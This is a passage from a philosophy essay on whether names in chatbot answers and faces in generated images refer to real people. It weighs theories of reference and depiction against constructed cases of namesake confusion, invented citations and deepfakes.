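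Rhee (2026), a physicist, accepts in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that reference can pass from people to models through text, but thinks that a historical chain alone does not explain how a model treats "Paris" differently in a sentence about the Louvre and in one about Texas. Rhee proposes that the context selects a referential profile, a structured set of ways to describe a thing, tell it apart from others, and correct mistakes about it. People's profiles include memories and perceptions, while a model's could consist only of numerical patterns that training has extracted from text. Experiments would have to show whether models keep namesakes apart in this way.

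Rhee also holds that a single occurrence is too little to form a stable profile, and that a fact must recur in many contexts before training fixes it, whereas Luke needed only one sentence. If generated names referred only where there is a profile, models could refer to celebrities but often not to private people. But Rhee means to add to the inherited history, not replace it, so a missing profile may show only that the model lacks reliable information about the nurse. That fits the example well, since the name came from the prompt and the solicitor's career came from somewhere else.

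### If only people refer

All of these accounts except Ostertag's look for reference in text whose producer may have no intentions. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think this is misguided. They follow Strawson in holding that people, rather than words, refer to things. People do so through their intentions and their mental models of the world, and language models, they argue, have neither. They say the ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader exactly the same data, but the reader suspects an intention only behind the message. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues had earlier called models "stochastic parrots" partly because no communicative intent lies behind their text.

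Green replies to Bender that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning even when the speaker means nothing by it, as in his Swahili example. The accidental photocopy example supports the same point in a case with no speaker. One can accept both examples and still agree with Baggio and Murphy that the model, as distinct from its words, refers to nobody.

They also object that models do not process words. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and it is hard to believe that "lessness" has a history of use going back to anything. The pieces of an unusual surname may have no such history either. Lederman and Mahowald also answer this objection, by imagining a model trained on letters. They hold that if it reliably produced real words, those words would have derivative meaning, because such meaning depends on which features of the data survive the process.

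Baggio and Murphy want to allow that generated text can be false. If a model writes a biography of Peano that contains errors, people need to be able to identify them, and they couldn't if "Peano" in the biography had nothing to do with Peano. They suggest that the output can be *about* whatever it would be about if a person had produced it, although nothing in it refers. In the nurse's case, this means imagining a person in the chatbot's place. If a neighbour heard the question "Who is Edith Marlowe?", understood who was meant, and replied with the same ten sentences, the neighbour would be lying about the nurse. So the chatbot's answer can be about her even if models' words don't refer.

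### What the disputes change for real people

The dispute about intentions takes up most of these papers but makes little difference to their conclusions about whether names refer. For a famous person, Baggio and Murphy reach nearly the same verdict as Koch and disagree only about the reason. For a private person whose name the user typed, the user had an intention even if the model had none, and several of the accounts can use that intention.

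Even if the sceptics were right and the chatbot's answer no more referred to anyone than the ants' trail does, the nurse could still lose a job over it, because people believe chatbots. No employer would take notice of a message in the sand. Wheeler's point about design helps explain the difference, since people have reason to trust a system built to give true answers, and the answer about Marlowe looks like the system's other answers.

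The verdict does change when the model itself comes up with a name that a real person happens to have, and when the prompt and the training data involve different people with the same name. In the first case, Koch can say that the text is about nobody, but a reader who knows the nurse may well think it is about her. In the second case, the user, who asked about the nurse, will probably take the answer to be about her. Someone who sees only the answer, copied onto a web page without the question, may know only of the solicitor and take it to be about her instead. Readers can therefore supply a referent when the words have none, but they may not all supply the same one.

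## Thought experiments on invented claims, shared names and fiction

Real chatbot answers are poorly suited to testing a theory of names because they do not come with a record of where each name and claim originated. In an invented case, one can stipulate the origins and then work out who the sentences are about under each theory. Philosophers devised such cases long before language models existed, and several apply to generated text with little change.

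### How a name gets into an answer

On the chain picture, two answers with exactly the same words can be about different people if the name entered them by different routes. One way to make sense of this, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "Alice" may be many names that look alike, each with its own convention and bearer, rather than a single name with many bearers. "Edith Marlowe" would then be several names, and whom an answer is about would depend on which of them it contains. They are all spelled the same, but the route by which the name entered the answer may show which one it is.

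The simplest route is through the user's prompt. The chain runs from the prompt back through the user to the person who bears the name, even if the user knows almost nothing about that person. For example, a user who asks about Edith Marlowe after receiving a misdelivered letter addressed to her has still joined a chain that leads to the Edith Marlowe the sender was writing to.

A retrieved page has its own chain, which runs through the writer to the person the writer had in mind. But a search for a name returns pages that contain the name, so a question about the dental nurse in Leeds can bring back a page about a solicitor in Cardiff. The model then computes its answer from a text that uses the same name for both people.

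Training data supply many chains of earlier uses, and for "Edith Marlowe" they may lead to three or four women. Human speakers face the same problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some ways of handling it. If earlier speakers applied a name to different individuals, one can hold that it now refers to nobody, or that there is no fact about which of them it refers to. Donnellan suggested counting only earlier uses that are part of the correct historical explanation of the particular utterance. This would help to decide whether the prompt or the training data determines whom the name refers to. The name is in the answer because the user typed it, and if the user had typed "Edna Marlowe", the answer would have used that name instead.

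Finally, a model can make up a full name by combining a first name and a surname. Each part has a long history of use, but neither history leads to a person with that full name, so combining them creates no chain of use leading to anyone.

A claim can reach a model's output by a different route from the name it is attached to. Most of the hard cases come from this mismatch.

### Ten claims and two women

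In a constructed example, a user asks, "Who is Edith Marlowe, the dental nurse in Leeds?" The answer uses the name once, in the first sentence, and "she" after that. It contains ten claims. Two of them, that she lives in Leeds and that she is a dental nurse, come from the prompt and are true of the nurse. Seven are true only of another Edith Marlowe: she qualified as a solicitor in 1998, became a partner in a Cardiff firm, handled house sales, took money from clients, went before a tribunal, lost her licence in 2014 and paid the money back. The tenth, that she wrote a memoir about it, is true of nobody because no such book exists.

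If all ten claims have equal weight, seven fit the solicitor and two fit the nurse. Seven is a majority, so according to the cluster theory the answer is about the solicitor, and it is wrong only about the town, the job and the memoir. If a chain through the prompt determines the reference, the answer is about the nurse, and eight of the ten claims are false.

Kripke complains in a footnote that the cluster theory turns "Peano discovered the axioms for number theory" from a misconception into a trivial truth. Similarly, the more details of the solicitor's life an answer about the nurse includes, the more of the answer comes out true here. The user wouldn't consider that an improvement, because they wanted to know about the nurse.

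A defender of the cluster theory could reply that the town and the job should count for more, because the user gave them in order to show which Edith Marlowe was meant. Let each of those two claims have weight w, and leave the rest at 1. Then:

nurse = 2w, solicitor = 7, total = 2w + 8

The solicitor still leads by 7 to 6 at a weight of 3, but the nurse leads by 8 to 7 at a weight of 4. Kripke points out that a theory of this kind has to specify the weighting, and it's hard to imagine what could show that a person's town should count four times as much as the loss of her licence, rather than three.

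These narrow leads are not majorities, either. Kripke's rule requires the winner to have more than half of the total weight. When w is 3, the total is 14 and the solicitor has exactly half. When w is 4, the total is 16 and the nurse has exactly half. So "Edith Marlowe" refers to nobody when w is anywhere from 3 to 4 inclusive, and the nurse wins only when w is above 4. This gap exists because the non-existent memoir adds 1 to the total but nothing to either woman's score. Without it, one of them would have a majority at every weight except 3.5. One could instead require only a sufficient plurality, as Kripke says Strawson did, but Strawson also gave all the properties equal weight, which makes the solicitor the referent again.

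Weighting claims equally still requires someone to decide how to divide the answer into claims. For example, "She lost her licence in 2014 for taking clients' money" could count as one claim or three.

Strawson considered a similar case, in which half of what people commonly say about Socrates is true of one man and the other half is true of another. He concludes, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a statement about Socrates would then be neither true nor false of Socrates as such, unless the speaker indicated which man was meant. The user's question seems to be such an indication. But if it can settle the matter when the claims are evenly split, it is hard to see why it should count for nothing when they favor one person 7 to 2.

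The chain picture has its own difficulty, which appears if we change the example slightly. Suppose the answer repeats the full name in every sentence, and the program took the seven sentences about the solicitor from a page about her. Lederman and Mahowald hold that a copied name keeps the reference of its original. If we apply that principle to each sentence separately, two sentences are about the nurse and seven are about the solicitor, and nine of the ten are true. Yet anyone who reads the answer will conclude that a dental nurse in Leeds stole from her clients. The original example avoids this result because each "she" takes its referent from the name in the first sentence. For the altered version, a chain theorist needs an extra principle, perhaps that a name keeps one referent throughout a continuous text unless something signals a change. Readers certainly assume this, but it is a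 principle about how the sentences of a text fit together, and the causal history of the individual names does not supply it.

On Evans's theory, a name refers to the person from whom most of the information associated with it derives. The result here depends on whose information counts. Seven items in the answer come from the solicitor, two come from the nurse by way of the user, and the memoir has no source, so the solicitor is the dominant source of the answer's information. But everything the user knew before asking comes from the nurse, so if the user's information counts, the answer is about the nurse.

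A user who believes the answer ends up with a mixture. *Evans*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, recounts a story of Evans's that shows what might happen next. A youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger arrives and lives as a hermit, and the old people mistake him for the youth and call him "Turnip". The younger townspeople pick up the name and go on using it for the hermit after the old people have died. The name becomes the hermit's if the old people passed on little about the youth, but if they passed on a great deal, it may still belong to the youth, and the younger people would admit that the hermit isn't Turnip if they learned the facts.

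The user is like the old people, who knew the nurse and mistook someone else's history for hers. Someone who finds the answer on a web page, without the question, is more like the younger townspeople, and seven of the ten things this reader learns come only from the solicitor's life. So on Evans's theory, the same ten claims could be false reports about the nurse when the user repeats them, and mostly true reports about the solicitor when the later reader does.

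### When every claim is false of everyone

The cluster theory treats a name as empty if nobody fits the claims associated with it. Kripke tests this with a second story about Gödel, after the one about Schmidt. In this story, nobody proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Atoms happened to scatter across a sheet of paper in the shape of a proof, and Gödel was lucky enough to be there. Arithmetic is actually complete, and the proof contains a subtle error. What most people believe about Gödel is then true of no one, but Kripke holds that they are still talking about Gödel and are wrong about him.

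If that is right, a wholly false answer can be about the nurse, as with Jonah, provided her name came from the prompt. If the model had made up the name as well, descriptivists and causal theorists would agree that the answer is about nobody, because nothing would connect it to anyone.

Evans thought that such a thin connection was not always enough. In another example from the University of Washington notes, a man in a pub joins a conversation about a certain Louis, who is in fact Louis XIII of France. Later, having completely forgotten the conversation, he says he thinks Louis was a basketball player. On Kripke's picture, he is talking about the king. Evans found this close to magic. His objection has some force against a name that a model learned from a single web page, if training preserved nothing about its bearer except the name. It has much less force against a name in a prompt, because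 the conversation in which the user introduced it is still going on.

Evans's own theory would need a dominant source, and ten baseless claims may have none. The user's information still comes from the nurse.

### A character with somebody's name

In the short story discussed earlier, the model makes up the name Edith Marlowe for a crooked solicitor. On Koch's account, the story is not about the nurse. The best-known argument for that conclusion is about Sherlock Holmes.

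In *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, a talk from 1973, Kripke asks what would follow if the Holmes stories were all true of one real detective whom Conan Doyle had never heard of. The description theory implies that Sherlock Holmes would then have existed. Kripke thinks this is wrong, and mentions the notices in novels which state that any resemblance to real people is coincidental. Such a notice may not be honest, but it makes sense. It means that even if the story fits a real person perfectly, it is not about that person, because there is no historical connection between the person and the book.

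He adds that if the detective sued for libel, the judge would rule against him once the coincidence was established. In a later footnote, he reports hearing that English libel law might favour the detective, though American law would not. He says this hardly affects the conceptual point. But if a ruling for the detective would not count against Kripke's view, the imagined ruling against the detective can't count in its favour, so the argument has to rest on the judgment that coincidence is not enough.

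That judgment seems sound, and an example from outside the law supports it. In the University of Washington notes, Tom believes that the oldest living European is Norwegian, but the oldest living European is an Italian, Giuseppe. Tom's description fits only Giuseppe, yet it would be absurd to say that Tom believes Giuseppe to be Norwegian, because he has no beliefs about Giuseppe.

If Holmes is nobody, sentences about him need another explanation. Kripke holds that an author only pretends that the name refers to someone, and so only pretends to say something about that person. In his view, such sentences express no genuine proposition, because if they did, we should be able to say in what circumstances it would have been true. Darwin might have become a detective in London and had all of Holmes's adventures, but he would still not have been Holmes, and neither would anyone else.

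This account removes what had looked like a strong reason for descriptivism. If the function of a name is simply to refer, it may seem puzzling that some names have no referent. Kripke answers that whatever the conditions for reference are, people can pretend that they hold when they don't. He concludes that names in fiction cannot be used to decide between theories of reference. He also says that the account carries over from pretence to mistakes. This matters for chatbots because someone who asks a factual question and is given the name of an invented solicitor is not taking part in a pretence. If the name is empty, it is empty in the way that "Vulcan" was when astronomers used it for a planet that turned out not to exist.

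Real people also appear in fiction under their own names. Frege called such names "mock proper names". If he meant that "Napoleon" in *War and Peace* fails to refer to Napoleon, Kripke disagrees and holds that Tolstoy was writing about the emperor. Whether a generated story is about a real person can depend on the prompt. If a user asks for a story in which "my neighbour Edith Marlowe" robs a bank, the story is about the neighbour, much as Tolstoy's novel is about Napoleon. If a user asks for a story about a bank robber and the model supplies the name, the story isn't about the neighbour, even if it matches the first one word for word.

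The case is less clear if the model took the name from texts about a real solicitor and gave it to an unrelated character. The aardvark's owner broke the connection by deciding to use the name for something else, and a model may not make such decisions. Perhaps the user's request for fiction can break the connection instead, since people who ask for a story generally expect its characters to be new.

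Another theory of names could give a different result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that "Alice" refers, on each occasion, to the most salient person with that name. If we applied this rule to the short story and ignored the pretence, the story would be about whichever Edith Marlowe came most readily to mind. For the nurse's colleagues, that would be the nurse. This seems wrong about the story's subject, though it may describe quite well how her colleagues would react.

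Their reaction can also change who is being referred to. Kripke reports David Lewis's remark that "Madagascar" could have become the island's name even if it had first named a mythical place, so a fictional name can come to refer to something real. Similarly, if the nurse's colleagues take the story to be about her and repeat it with her in mind, they say false things about her, even if the story itself contained none.

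### Objections to Kripke's account of fiction

Kripke also holds the more controversial view that fictional characters exist. He thinks they are abstract objects that depend on what people do, as nations do. When a critic calls Hamlet the most discussed character in Shakespeare, "Hamlet" refers to one of these objects. Whether such a character exists depends on whether anybody wrote the work.

Kripke is uneasy about what this implies for "Sherlock Holmes does not exist", which seems true. If the name refers to the character, the sentence is false, because the character exists. If the name is empty, there should be no proposition to be true. Nor can the sentence just mean that the name has no referent, because statements about existence are not generally about whether a name refers. Moses, for example, could have existed without anyone calling him "Moses". Kripke tentatively suggests that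 people sometimes reject a whole class of statements without making one of their own. For example, we can say that there are no bandersnatches in Dubuque without knowing what a bandersnatch would be.

Louis Rouillé (2024), in *Names: full, empty, real, and fictional*, objects to the abstract characters themselves. Jekyll and Hyde would seem to require two abstract characters, though they are one man in the story. In Hardy's novel, sixteen indistinguishable policemen arrest Tess at Stonehenge, and it is odd to suppose that Hardy thereby created sixteen characters. Rouillé's main counterexample is Lieutenant Kizhe, from a 1928 story by Yury Tynyanov. An army clerk's slip of the pen puts a nonexistent man on a list of promotions. Kizhe rises through the ranks and marries, and when the emperor wants to congratulate him, the officials report that he has died. Readers don't pretend that "Kizhe"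 refers to anybody, because even within the story it doesn't. Yet Kizhe seems to be as much a fictional character as Madame Bovary. If so, pretended reference cannot be what creates characters, and Rouillé returns to the older view that fictional names are empty.

This dispute does not affect people who share a name with a character. "Edith Marlowe" in the short story does not refer to the nurse, whether it refers to an abstract object or to nothing. Kizhe is still a useful comparison for a hallucinated person, since a copying error produced him and an institution then acted on it. But his name was so unusual that no real person was mistaken for him. The people a model invents tend to have ordinary names, which real people usually share.

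### A real person under another name

An author can also write about a real person under a different name. Lederman and Mahowald's "Marion Starlight", who was evidently Robespierre, is one example. For an example with a private person, suppose a user describes the nurse's street, employer and grey dog, and asks for a story in which she is called Dora Finch and steals from patients.

Kripke's argument about Holmes does not protect the user here, because it depended on there being no historical connection between the detective and the book, and in this case there is one. But a connection is not always enough, as with Santa Claus and the saint. Kripke calls it a delicate matter to distinguish a mythical character who grew out of a real person from a real person about whom people merely have false beliefs, and he expects borderline cases. A notice from the author does not settle the question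 either, because it may be part of the fiction, like the statement in the preface to *Lolita* that the names are not the real ones.

The theories give different results as the story moves away from the facts. Suppose it contains six details that the user took from the nurse's life and nine inventions that are true of nobody. On the cluster theory, "Dora Finch" is an empty name, because the nurse fits only 6 of the 15 details, which is less than a majority. On Evans's theory, she remains the dominant source, because the inventions have no source and so don't count against her. On the chain picture, the result depends on how the name was introduced. If the user chose "Dora Finch" as a name for the nurse, that was a baptism, and the name refers to her. If a model put the name together itself and attached details from its training data to it, it's doubtful that a baptism took place.

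Evans's theory fits this case best, because it agrees with what most of the nurse's acquaintances would presumably say. An author who takes a real person's life story and adds invented crimes is still writing about that person, however many crimes the author adds.

### A real author and a paper that does not exist

Chatbots sometimes cite works that nobody has written. *Denotation Without Answerability*, an essay by anotherpanacea, discusses *Matter of Bourguignon*, a court case that a model invented and a lawyer named Lee put in a brief. Anotherpanacea asks whether such a citation fails to refer to something or was never in a position to refer at all, and sides with Russell that a phrase can be meaningful and usable even if it stands for no object. Lawyers find and assess authorities by their form, and because this citation had the right form, it took up a court's time before anyone discovered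 that the case did not exist.

An invented paper usually has a named author, and the author may be real. Suppose a chatbot cites a 2019 paper by Priya Lindgren, a hydrologist in this constructed example, which supposedly found that dams warm rivers. Lindgren exists, but the paper does not. Let T stand for "is a paper with this title", W for "wrote" and l for Lindgren. Then "Lindgren wrote a paper with this title" means

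∃x (Tx ∧ W(l, x))

This is false because nothing is T, but it is still about Lindgren because l refers to her. "The paper with this title is well known", by contrast, is not about her. So even though the paper doesn't exist, the citation still refers to a real hydrologist and credits her with a finding that she never made and might think absurd.

Her name probably came from the training data, so whether the citation refers to her depends on how many chains the name has there. Kripke contrasts the teacher's story about George Smith with a lesson in which pupils who have never heard of Newton are told that he was the first person to think that a force pulls things to the earth. The pupils now have a false belief about Newton, and Kripke suggests that the case is different for famous people. A researcher with a distinctive name and thirty papers is in much the same position as Newton, at least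 among hydrologists. If the citation gives only "J. Smith", the case is closer to that of George Smith, and there may be no fact about which J. Smith it credits with the work.

Descriptivists have to decide how much of the surrounding literature belongs to the cluster of descriptions associated with the name. If the cluster contains only what is in the citation, the name refers to no one, because nobody wrote the paper. If it contains what hydrologists generally know about Lindgren, the name clearly refers to her.

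### The verdicts compared

The table gives each theory's result for the five cases. In the first two cases, the name comes from a prompt about the nurse.

| Case | Cluster theory | Chain of uses | Evans's dominant source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims true of the nurse, seven of the solicitor, one of nobody | The solicitor at equal weights; nobody or the nurse if town and job count for more | The nurse | The solicitor on the answer's information; the nurse on the user's |
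| Every claim false of everyone | Nobody | The nurse | Perhaps nobody on the answer's information; the nurse on the user's |
| A short-story character happens to share the nurse's name | Nobody, or a stranger whom the story fits | No real person | No real person |
| A character has the nurse's life under a new name | The nurse, if enough of the details survive | The nurse, if someone introduced the new name for her | The nurse |
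| A real researcher's name is on a paper that does not exist | The researcher, if her wider reputation counts | The researcher, if the name is distinctive | The researcher, if the name is distinctive |

The theories mostly agree about fictional characters who match real people by coincidence and about invented papers attributed to well-known authors. They disagree most about text that mixes up two people with the same name and about biographies that are entirely false. These are also the cases where an answer presented as fact poses the greatest risk to a private person.

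In the namesake case, the chain through the prompt gives the best verdict for the user, who asked about one woman and got another woman's crimes. But the example starts with the user's question, and the case might seem different if it started elsewhere. Suppose the solicitor comes across the answer on a web page. She reads that Edith Marlowe qualified in 1998, became a partner in Cardiff, took clients' money and lost her licence in 2014. She would surely think that the page was about her and had got her town and job wrong. Either woman could reasonably think the page was about her, and the judgment that supports the chain picture may depend partly on the order in which the story is told. A philosopher who makes up the story also chooses the order, and can only find out how much it matters by putting both versions to other people.

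The thought experiment is also limited because it stipulates where the text came from. The same ten sentences could have come from a retrieved page or from the training data, and neither woman could tell which by reading them. An invented case also can't show how often models mix up namesakes, which has to be measured.

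## Arguments over when a generated image is of a real person

A generated picture can harm a real person without containing a name. Suppose Edith Marlowe's employer sees a realistic image of a woman with Marlowe's face taking cash from a till. The employer will think it is Marlowe, whatever prompt produced it. Philosophers call the relation between a picture and its subject "depiction". They developed their theories of it with paintings and photographs in mind, and generated images don't fit neatly into either category.

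### Resemblance, intention and recognition

Plato suggested that a painting imitates the shape and colour of its object, and it is still natural to think that pictures depict whatever they resemble. Nelson Goodman argued against the simplest version of this idea in 1968. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) explains his objections. Everything resembles itself, but few things depict themselves. A sitter also resembles a portrait as much as the portrait resembles the sitter, though the sitter doesn't depict the portrait. And a copy of a portrait looks more like the original canvas than like any person, but it isn't a picture of a canvas.

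John Hyman thinks that resemblance explains only how a picture presents its subject, and that the artist's intention normally determines whom it portrays. Kramskoy painted Tolstoy in 1873 as a dark-haired man seated in a black smock, and Repin painted him in 1901 as a grey-haired man standing in a white one. In the terms Frege used for names, the portraits have the same reference (Tolstoy) but different senses (the ways they present him).

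Wittgenstein had said much the same about portraits, and Richard Wollheim built a theory on it. Wollheim imagines someone marking a surface so that other people will see a bison in it. The surface depicts a bison only if they can, and in that case anyone who sees something else in it sees it incorrectly. Critics reply that a sentence can mean something its speaker did not intend, and that the same could be true of a picture.

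Goodman thought that the marks and the conventions for reading them settle what a picture denotes, whatever its maker had in mind. But then a portrait works like a description and portrays everyone who fits it, and it is hard to see how an inaccurate portrait could portray its sitter at all. Kripke found the same problems in descriptivism. Goodman also usefully distinguished two uses of "a picture of". The phrase can relate a picture to something that exists, as when we call Goya's portrait a picture of the Duke of Wellington. It can also just tell us what kind of picture something is, as when we call a Rubens a picture of Pegasus, who never existed. Most generated pictures "of a dental nurse" are presumably of the second kind and depict no particular nurse.

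A fourth group of theories starts from the viewer. Flint Schier held that a picture of something triggers the viewer's ability to recognise that thing. This explains why people need no training to read a new picture of someone they know. But he also described a blank canvas that gives people the illusion of seeing a portrait of Marilyn Monroe, and presumably the canvas depicts nobody. A further problem arises when the subject is a private person, because her friends will recognise her in a picture where strangers see only a woman in a tunic.

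### Twins, a police artist and Julius Caesar

The American philosopher David Kaplan gave a causal answer in *Quantifying In* (1968), a paper mainly about the logic of belief. He distinguishes a picture's descriptive content, the features that make it resemble someone, from its genetic character, the chain of events that produced it. Whom the picture is *of* depends on its genetic character. That person must play a significant part in the causal chain and must also serve as the picture's object. Without the second condition, all of an artist's paintings would be of the artist.

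Kaplan reports that one recent photograph of himself resembles the comedian Steve Allen and another resembles nothing on earth. Both are still photographs of Kaplan. A good picture of one identical twin also resembles the other, but it is a picture only of the twin who sat for it. If the twins sit separately, the two portraits may be indistinguishable and still be of different people. Who a picture is of therefore depends on that particular picture's history, and two identical image files could differ in who they are of, just as two answers with the same words can be about different people named Edith Marlowe.

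The chain from a person to a picture can be long, and the likeness can be lost along it. Kaplan counts a police artist's sketch, drawn from witnesses' descriptions, as a picture of the criminal even if it looks nothing like the criminal. He says the same of copies descended from an imaginary photograph of Julius Caesar, which was photocopied and televised to a monastery, where a monk copied it by hand, and so on through the ages. In a note, he credits Kripke with the corresponding principle for names.

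In two other examples, by contrast, a picture resembles real people but is not of any of them. A police artist who draws Santa Claus from a careful reading of a poem has drawn nobody, even if many people dress up to match the drawing. Kaplan then imagines an artist who combines facial features according to how common they are and correctly judges that the result will look like someone. That person played no special part in producing the picture, so it is not of them. An image model asked for an ordinary face does something quite similar.

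Kaplan does not define what it means to serve as a picture's object, and "significant" is vague. Both problems matter for generated images, because photographs of a great many people play some part in every face a model generates.

### From a name to a face

Many image models, including Stable Diffusion, learn from captioned pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and a numerical encoding of its caption. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and gradually removes it using the model's predictions, which are guided by an encoding of the user's prompt. If thousands of captions contained "Abraham Lincoln", using that name in a prompt steers the process towards features that the pictures with those captions had in common.

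An image generator links a name to a face through the text of the prompt. In *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, Magnus (2023) asked a version of Stable Diffusion for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and got a recognisable Lincoln. When Magnus spelled the name "Ehbruham Lynkon", the face was not particularly like Lincoln's. The comparison uses only one image for each prompt. A system that corrects spelling before it generates an image might produce Lincoln from the misspelled name, but the face would still depend on finding the right word.

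If the training data contained no captioned photograph of Edith Marlowe, the prompt "Edith Marlowe, dental nurse in Leeds" produces a plausible woman in a tunic who looks like Marlowe only by chance. The name in the prompt has a causal link to Marlowe that the face in the image lacks. If the user adds that she has a broken nose and a grey streak in her hair, the user is like the witnesses in Kaplan's example and the model is like the police artist, so the image is arguably of her even if it looks like someone else.

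Users can also give a model her face directly. One method is fine-tuning, in which someone continues training the model on perhaps twenty labeled photographs of her until the label reliably produces her features. Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes* describes a similar method for audio and video, which centrally involves training an algorithm on thousands of recordings of one person. Another method is to upload a photograph and ask for a change. The model then uses the numbers that make up her picture directly, so it doesn't need a caption to identify her.

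### Seeing someone through a photograph

Comparison with photographs helps show how closely a generated image is linked to a real person. Kendall Walton argued in 1984 that we literally see our dead relatives when we look at photographs of them. *On the Epistemic Value of Photographs* (Cohen and Meskin 2004) sets out one of Walton's grounds, that a photograph depends on the scene in front of the camera. If your ancestor had been smiling instead of frowning, the photograph would have looked different whatever the photographer believed, whereas a painting shows only what the painter noticed or thought was there.

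A mechanical causal link can't be enough for seeing. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton takes up Edwin Martin's objection that an earthquake causes the line on a seismograph just as mechanically, yet nobody sees the earthquake through the line. Walton had already imagined a machine that detects light and prints a description of the scene, and thought it obvious that reading the printout isn't seeing the scene. He suggested that the difference lies in the mistakes people are apt to make. Someone reading a description may confuse a house with a horse or a hearse, while someone looking at a photograph, as in ordinary vision, more easily confuses a house with a barn. Other critics object that I can see where a coffee cup is in relation to me, but I can't tell where Lincoln is in relation to me by looking at his photograph.

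Magnus finds it harder than one might expect to rebut the argument that we also see Lincoln in the generated picture. Neither Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln nor the engineers' influenced the generated face, but Lincoln's actual face did. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs in the training data would have shown it, and the generated nose would probably be different. The training data presumably also include paintings of Lincoln, but one could train a model on photographs alone. Users can shape an image by revising the prompt and choosing among the results, but Magnus took the first image generated.

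Magnus rejects the conclusion because of Walton's point about mistakes. A prompt for an orange colour scheme can produce pictures of the fruit, and misspelling a person's name can produce an image without that person's face. Generated images can reflect verbal mistakes as well as visual ones, so they are less transparent than photographs, whether or not photographs are fully transparent.

The nose example also applies to private people. If Edith Marlowe had lost her nose, the picture generated from her name alone would be the same, but a picture from a model fine-tuned on her photographs would change, and so would an edited photograph of her. Magnus's objection is also much weaker in the last two cases. A misunderstood instruction may put the wrong hat on the woman in an uploaded photograph, but it won't usually turn her into someone else. Magnus similarly says that when a cut-out hat is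 pasted onto a photograph of Lincoln, the part that shows Lincoln keeps its mechanical connection to him.

None of this settles what a picture depicts. The face stamped on a penny depicts Lincoln, though nobody sees him through it. Magnus deliberately leaves depiction aside.

### Whether anyone has to mean it

Many philosophers hold that a picture depicts something only if its maker had a relevant intention about that thing appearing in it. This requirement is called the intentional standard of correctness. In *Depiction and synthetic images*, Masotti (2026) argues that generated images are strong counterexamples to it.

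Trouble arises when a user with nobody in mind asks for "a genius physicist with wild white hair" and gets a face that anyone would take for Einstein's. The user didn't intend to depict Einstein, and it is hard to attribute that intention to the developers instead. Perhaps they meant the system to draw whomever a prompt names, but this prompt named no one. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a case in which the intention is even more thoroughly absent. A lottery program picks a victim at random from a store of public photographs and makes a deepfake, and the man who started the program never learns whose face it used. The deepfake still seems to be of the victim.

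Masotti considers three responses and finds none of them satisfactory. The first is to adopt a theory of depiction that does without intentions, but Masotti argues that generated images are counterexamples to such theories too. The second is to base depiction on a different intention, but Masotti doubts that any candidate is plausible. The third is to conclude that synthetic images do not depict anything, which avoids the counterexamples but has implications that are hard to accept, including for ethics. If someone fakes a picture of the nurse robbing a till, for example, she would have to complain about it without saying that it depicts her.

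Kaplan's account belongs to the first group. It handles the lottery well, because the victim's photograph supplies both the cause and the object, but it is less clear about the physicist. When somebody takes a photograph, pointing the camera settles who the object is. When a model is trained on captioned pictures, the captions help settle who the object is, and people wrote many of them with Einstein in mind. So one could say that the picture is of Einstein if his photographs shaped the face, and that the intentions behind it belong to people who never saw the prompt. This resembles Koch's view that names in generated text keep the reference they had in the training texts.

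### Two connections and a forged cheque

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that anyone who turns an innocent public photograph into pornography needs the consent of the person pictured, even though that person took part in no sexual act and nobody has intruded on anything private. Consent is needed because the image is "of" that person in one or both of two senses. The person may be identifiable in it, or may have what Benn calls a material connection to it, like the connection between a photograph and whoever stood in front of the camera.

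Benn argues that identifiability alone may not be enough to make an image a depiction of someone. In Putnam's original version of the ant story, an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and means nothing by the trail, so it does not depict him. Identifiability is not necessary either. A photograph of you that is blurred or taken from the neck down is still of you, even if you can't recognize yourself in it.

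The material connection also has limits as a test of whom an image is of. A photographer is as much a cause of the photograph as the sitter is, and Benn also considers someone who leaves a handprint in the wet paint of a fence that later appears in a pornographic image. Benn claims no clear answer to such cases, but thinks that where there is a material connection, a closer resemblance gives a person a stronger claim. Editing doesn't generally break the connection. Victorian studios removed freckles and slimmed waists, and phones now apply filters before the picture is taken, so no sharp line separates ordinary photographs from doctored ones. But the connection is perhaps too weak if all that survives of your photograph is one pixel, used to set the colour of somebody's skin.

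Generative models make this question of degree much harder. Benn observes in a note that if the chain never breaks, everyone whose photographs helped to train a model could object to any pornography it generates. That seems to include far too many people. It would be more plausible to require that the person's photographs noticeably affected the generated face, as the example of Lincoln's nose illustrates.

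Kirkpatrick argues that a pornographic deepfake wrongs the person it depicts by taking away her authority over her own image. He starts from a case of Carl Öhman's, in which a man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman from her public photographs, and neither she nor anyone else can ever find out. Her reputation and peace of mind are unharmed, yet many people think he has wronged her. Kirkpatrick admits that not everyone shares this reaction and offers his account to those who do. He compares the man to a creditor who steals your chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly what you owe him, even though only you had the authority to sign it.

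This authority can't extend to every use of a face, or it would be wrong to show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph. Kirkpatrick therefore distinguishes depiction from simulation. A hobbyist who paints a celebrity from a photograph uses their own skill to interpret the celebrity. A deepfake program uses the person's biometric data, such as measurable features of the face, as raw material. This distinction is nearly the same as Walton's between paintings and photographs. Oddly, it implies that a painter skilled enough to fake a photograph of the nurse by hand would not have conscripted her data, although the picture could harm her just as much. Kirkpatrick could still condemn the painting for that harm.

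### Five cases

The table shows how the four standards apply to five generated images if the training data includes photographs of the celebrity but not of the stranger in the fourth case.

| Image | Resemblance | Causal origin | Maker's intention | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity, requested by name | Yes, if the likeness is good | Yes, through training photographs | Yes | Yes, by the public |
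| An edited photograph of a private person | Yes, if the edit keeps the face | Yes | Yes | By people who know the person |
| A celebrity's lookalike, produced without a name | Yes | Yes, if the celebrity's photographs shaped the face | Only if the user had the celebrity in mind | Yes, by the public |
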